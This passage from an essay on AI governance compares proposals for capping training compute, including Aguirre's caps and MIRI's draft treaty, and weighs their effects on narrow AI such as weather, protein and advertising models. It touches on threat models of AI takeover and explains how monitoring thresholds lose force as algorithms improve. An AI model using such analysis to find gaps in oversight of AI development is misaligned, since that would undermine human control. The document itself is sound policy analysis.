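Developers of the third kind would also be liable for any harm their systems caused, whether or not they were at fault. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was narrow, weak, passive or safe.

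This protects narrow AI well in clear cases, but less clearly at the boundary. For example, Aguirre classes MuZero, a program that learned board games and video games, as both general and intelligent, so its developers would have to register it. Someone who regards a few dozen games as a small family of tasks would call it narrow.

Aguirre's way of counting compute could cause larger problems for narrow products. When a company trains a small model on a large model's output, or adapts an existing model, he adds the earlier model's compute to the new model's total. A hospital's radiology program could therefore exceed the cap because of the general-purpose model it started from, even if the hospital's own training took a day. The rule closes a loophole, but it also makes a cap on general models apply to narrow products made from them.

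Large narrow clusters would face some supervision too. In Aguirre's example of enforcing the caps, any cluster with fast connections and a speed of at least 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would need regular permission to continue computing. Reaching that speed takes about 1,000 H100s, so the rule would cover the clusters Meta uses for GEM and Tesla uses for driving. The chips could enforce the rule by stopping when the permission ran out.

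### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose much lower limits. Their draft treaty between the United States, China and other countries is meant to prevent superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks) and to stop progress before an AGI can take over AI research. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³ FLOP.

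The draft would also require owners to move any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, into a monitored site. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. A prohibited run would therefore be impractically slow on a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring.

The next table applies the limits on new training runs to the models compared earlier. Several of the compute figures are rough estimates.

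| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Under the draft treaty | Under a cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (chess, first four hours) | Under 10²² | Unrestricted | Allowed |
| GraphCast (weather) | About 10²² | At the limit for monitoring | Allowed |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B (proteins) | 6 × 10²³ | Needs approval | Allowed |
| Evo 2 (genomes) | 2 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Allowed |
| GEM (advertising) | 2 × 10²⁵ | Prohibited | Allowed |
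| Grok 4 (general) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Largest models of 2026 (general) | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Prohibited | Prohibited |

MIRI's limits would therefore stop some clearly narrow training runs, although its staff want to preserve narrow AI. The draft encourages safe systems with a specific application, such as self-driving cars. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and says that the treaty's technical body could authorise special training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes. A new version of Evo 2 might get such an exception, but an advertising model seems less likely to. It is unclear whether a driving model would. Tesla's Cortex 2 cluster, running at 40% of its theoretical speed, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours.

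*Taking control* (2023) also suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, on the grounds that the vast majority of AI development needs far less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists proposals from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The lowest would cause trouble for weather forecasters, while the highest would affect only the largest narrow models. Nobody knows how much compute AGI needs, so nobody can say which limit would prevent it.

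### Why compute limits lead to limits on research

A fixed limit becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, inspectors will have to watch ever smaller clusters. Starting from 16 H100s, the threshold would fall to about five after one year, about two after two years and less than one after three. After about five years, inspectors would have to watch single graphics cards like the one in Byrnes's gaming PC, so the limit would affect people who play video games as well as companies with narrow AI.

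Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some research as well. The draft would cover methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, and more efficient AI chips, which would also benefit narrow AI. Developers of monitored models could use only techniques on an approved list, so a new technique would need approval even if it came from a weather forecasting company.

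An AGI-specific method would be the ideal target for such a restriction, because a government could prohibit research on it without hindering narrow AI. But a law can't name a method that nobody has discovered. In an online discussion of the draft, one reader proposed tests that an official could apply instead. Under one of them, a system would be banned if it still worked well when other researchers copied it into a different field. That test would cover AlphaZero's algorithm, which needed hardly any changes to go from chess to shogi. A co-author replied that they didn't yet have good answers about the details.

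If Byrnes is right about how little hardware AGI needs, the research rules would matter much more than the compute limits. He estimates that the brain's computation over its first 20 years totals 6 × 10²² FLOP, well under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for new training runs. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would not work if a different approach to AI succeeded with far less compute.

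### Precursors

A lawyer with experience at technology companies has argued that a ban on AGI has to define it by its precursors. Some campaigners want to prohibit any AI that could lead to human extinction, but a court could be sure that a system met this definition only after the extinction, when no courts would exist. The lawyer would instead ban precursors such as a system's ability to copy itself without help, and penalise companies for breaking the ban whether or not any harm followed. European data protection law already allows a company to be fined for poor security even if nobody has stolen its data.

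The lawyer also disagrees with Benson-Tilsen about vague definitions, arguing that society can survive an occasional wrong verdict in a murder trial but might not survive even one AGI. The lawyer adds that companies get good at obeying only the letter of a law, as they do with taxes, and can treat fines as a cost of doing business. A reader with experience of Japan's tax authority replied that officials there do penalise companies for violating the spirit of the rules, and that this works because the officials are professional and explain their decisions.

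A ban on a precursor will work if AGI can't exist without it, even if narrow AI uses it too. The ban won't harm narrow AI if narrow AI has no use for the precursor. A government that was worried enough might accept some harm to narrow AI, but it would gain little from banning something AGI could do without. Another reader cited the US assault weapons ban as a warning, because it defined the banned guns largely by features that had little to do with how deadly they were and left powerful hunting rifles legal.

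### The comparison with uranium

Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most easily. Most power stations use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both. Enrichment therefore has a large civilian use, and governments control it according to the level of enrichment. Inspectors pay particular attention to uranium enriched above 20%, and treat a quantity of it containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb.

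Some civilian research reactors run on highly enriched uranium, so controlling it depends on a gap between what most civilians need and what a weapon needs. Compute has a similar gap, since the largest general models use far more of it than the largest narrow ones. Compute is also easier to control in one way, because engineers can build a chip that stops working without permission, as Aguirre proposes, but can't do that with uranium.

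The differences make AI harder to control. Physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, and that amount will barely change in ten years, whereas the compute needed for AGI is unknown and probably falling. Scher and colleagues add that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring them. The world has survived a few more nuclear powers, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

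The gap in AI is also closing from both sides. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, would be five times GEM's estimated training compute and about a thirteenth of what the largest general models of 2026 used. If GEM's compute keeps quadrupling every year, Meta will reach the cap in about 14 months. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, in about two years and four months developers will be able to match today's largest general models without exceeding the cap. Officials could exempt GEM if they also considered what a model can do, as the European Commission does, but that wouldn't stop developers from using better algorithms to stay under the cap.
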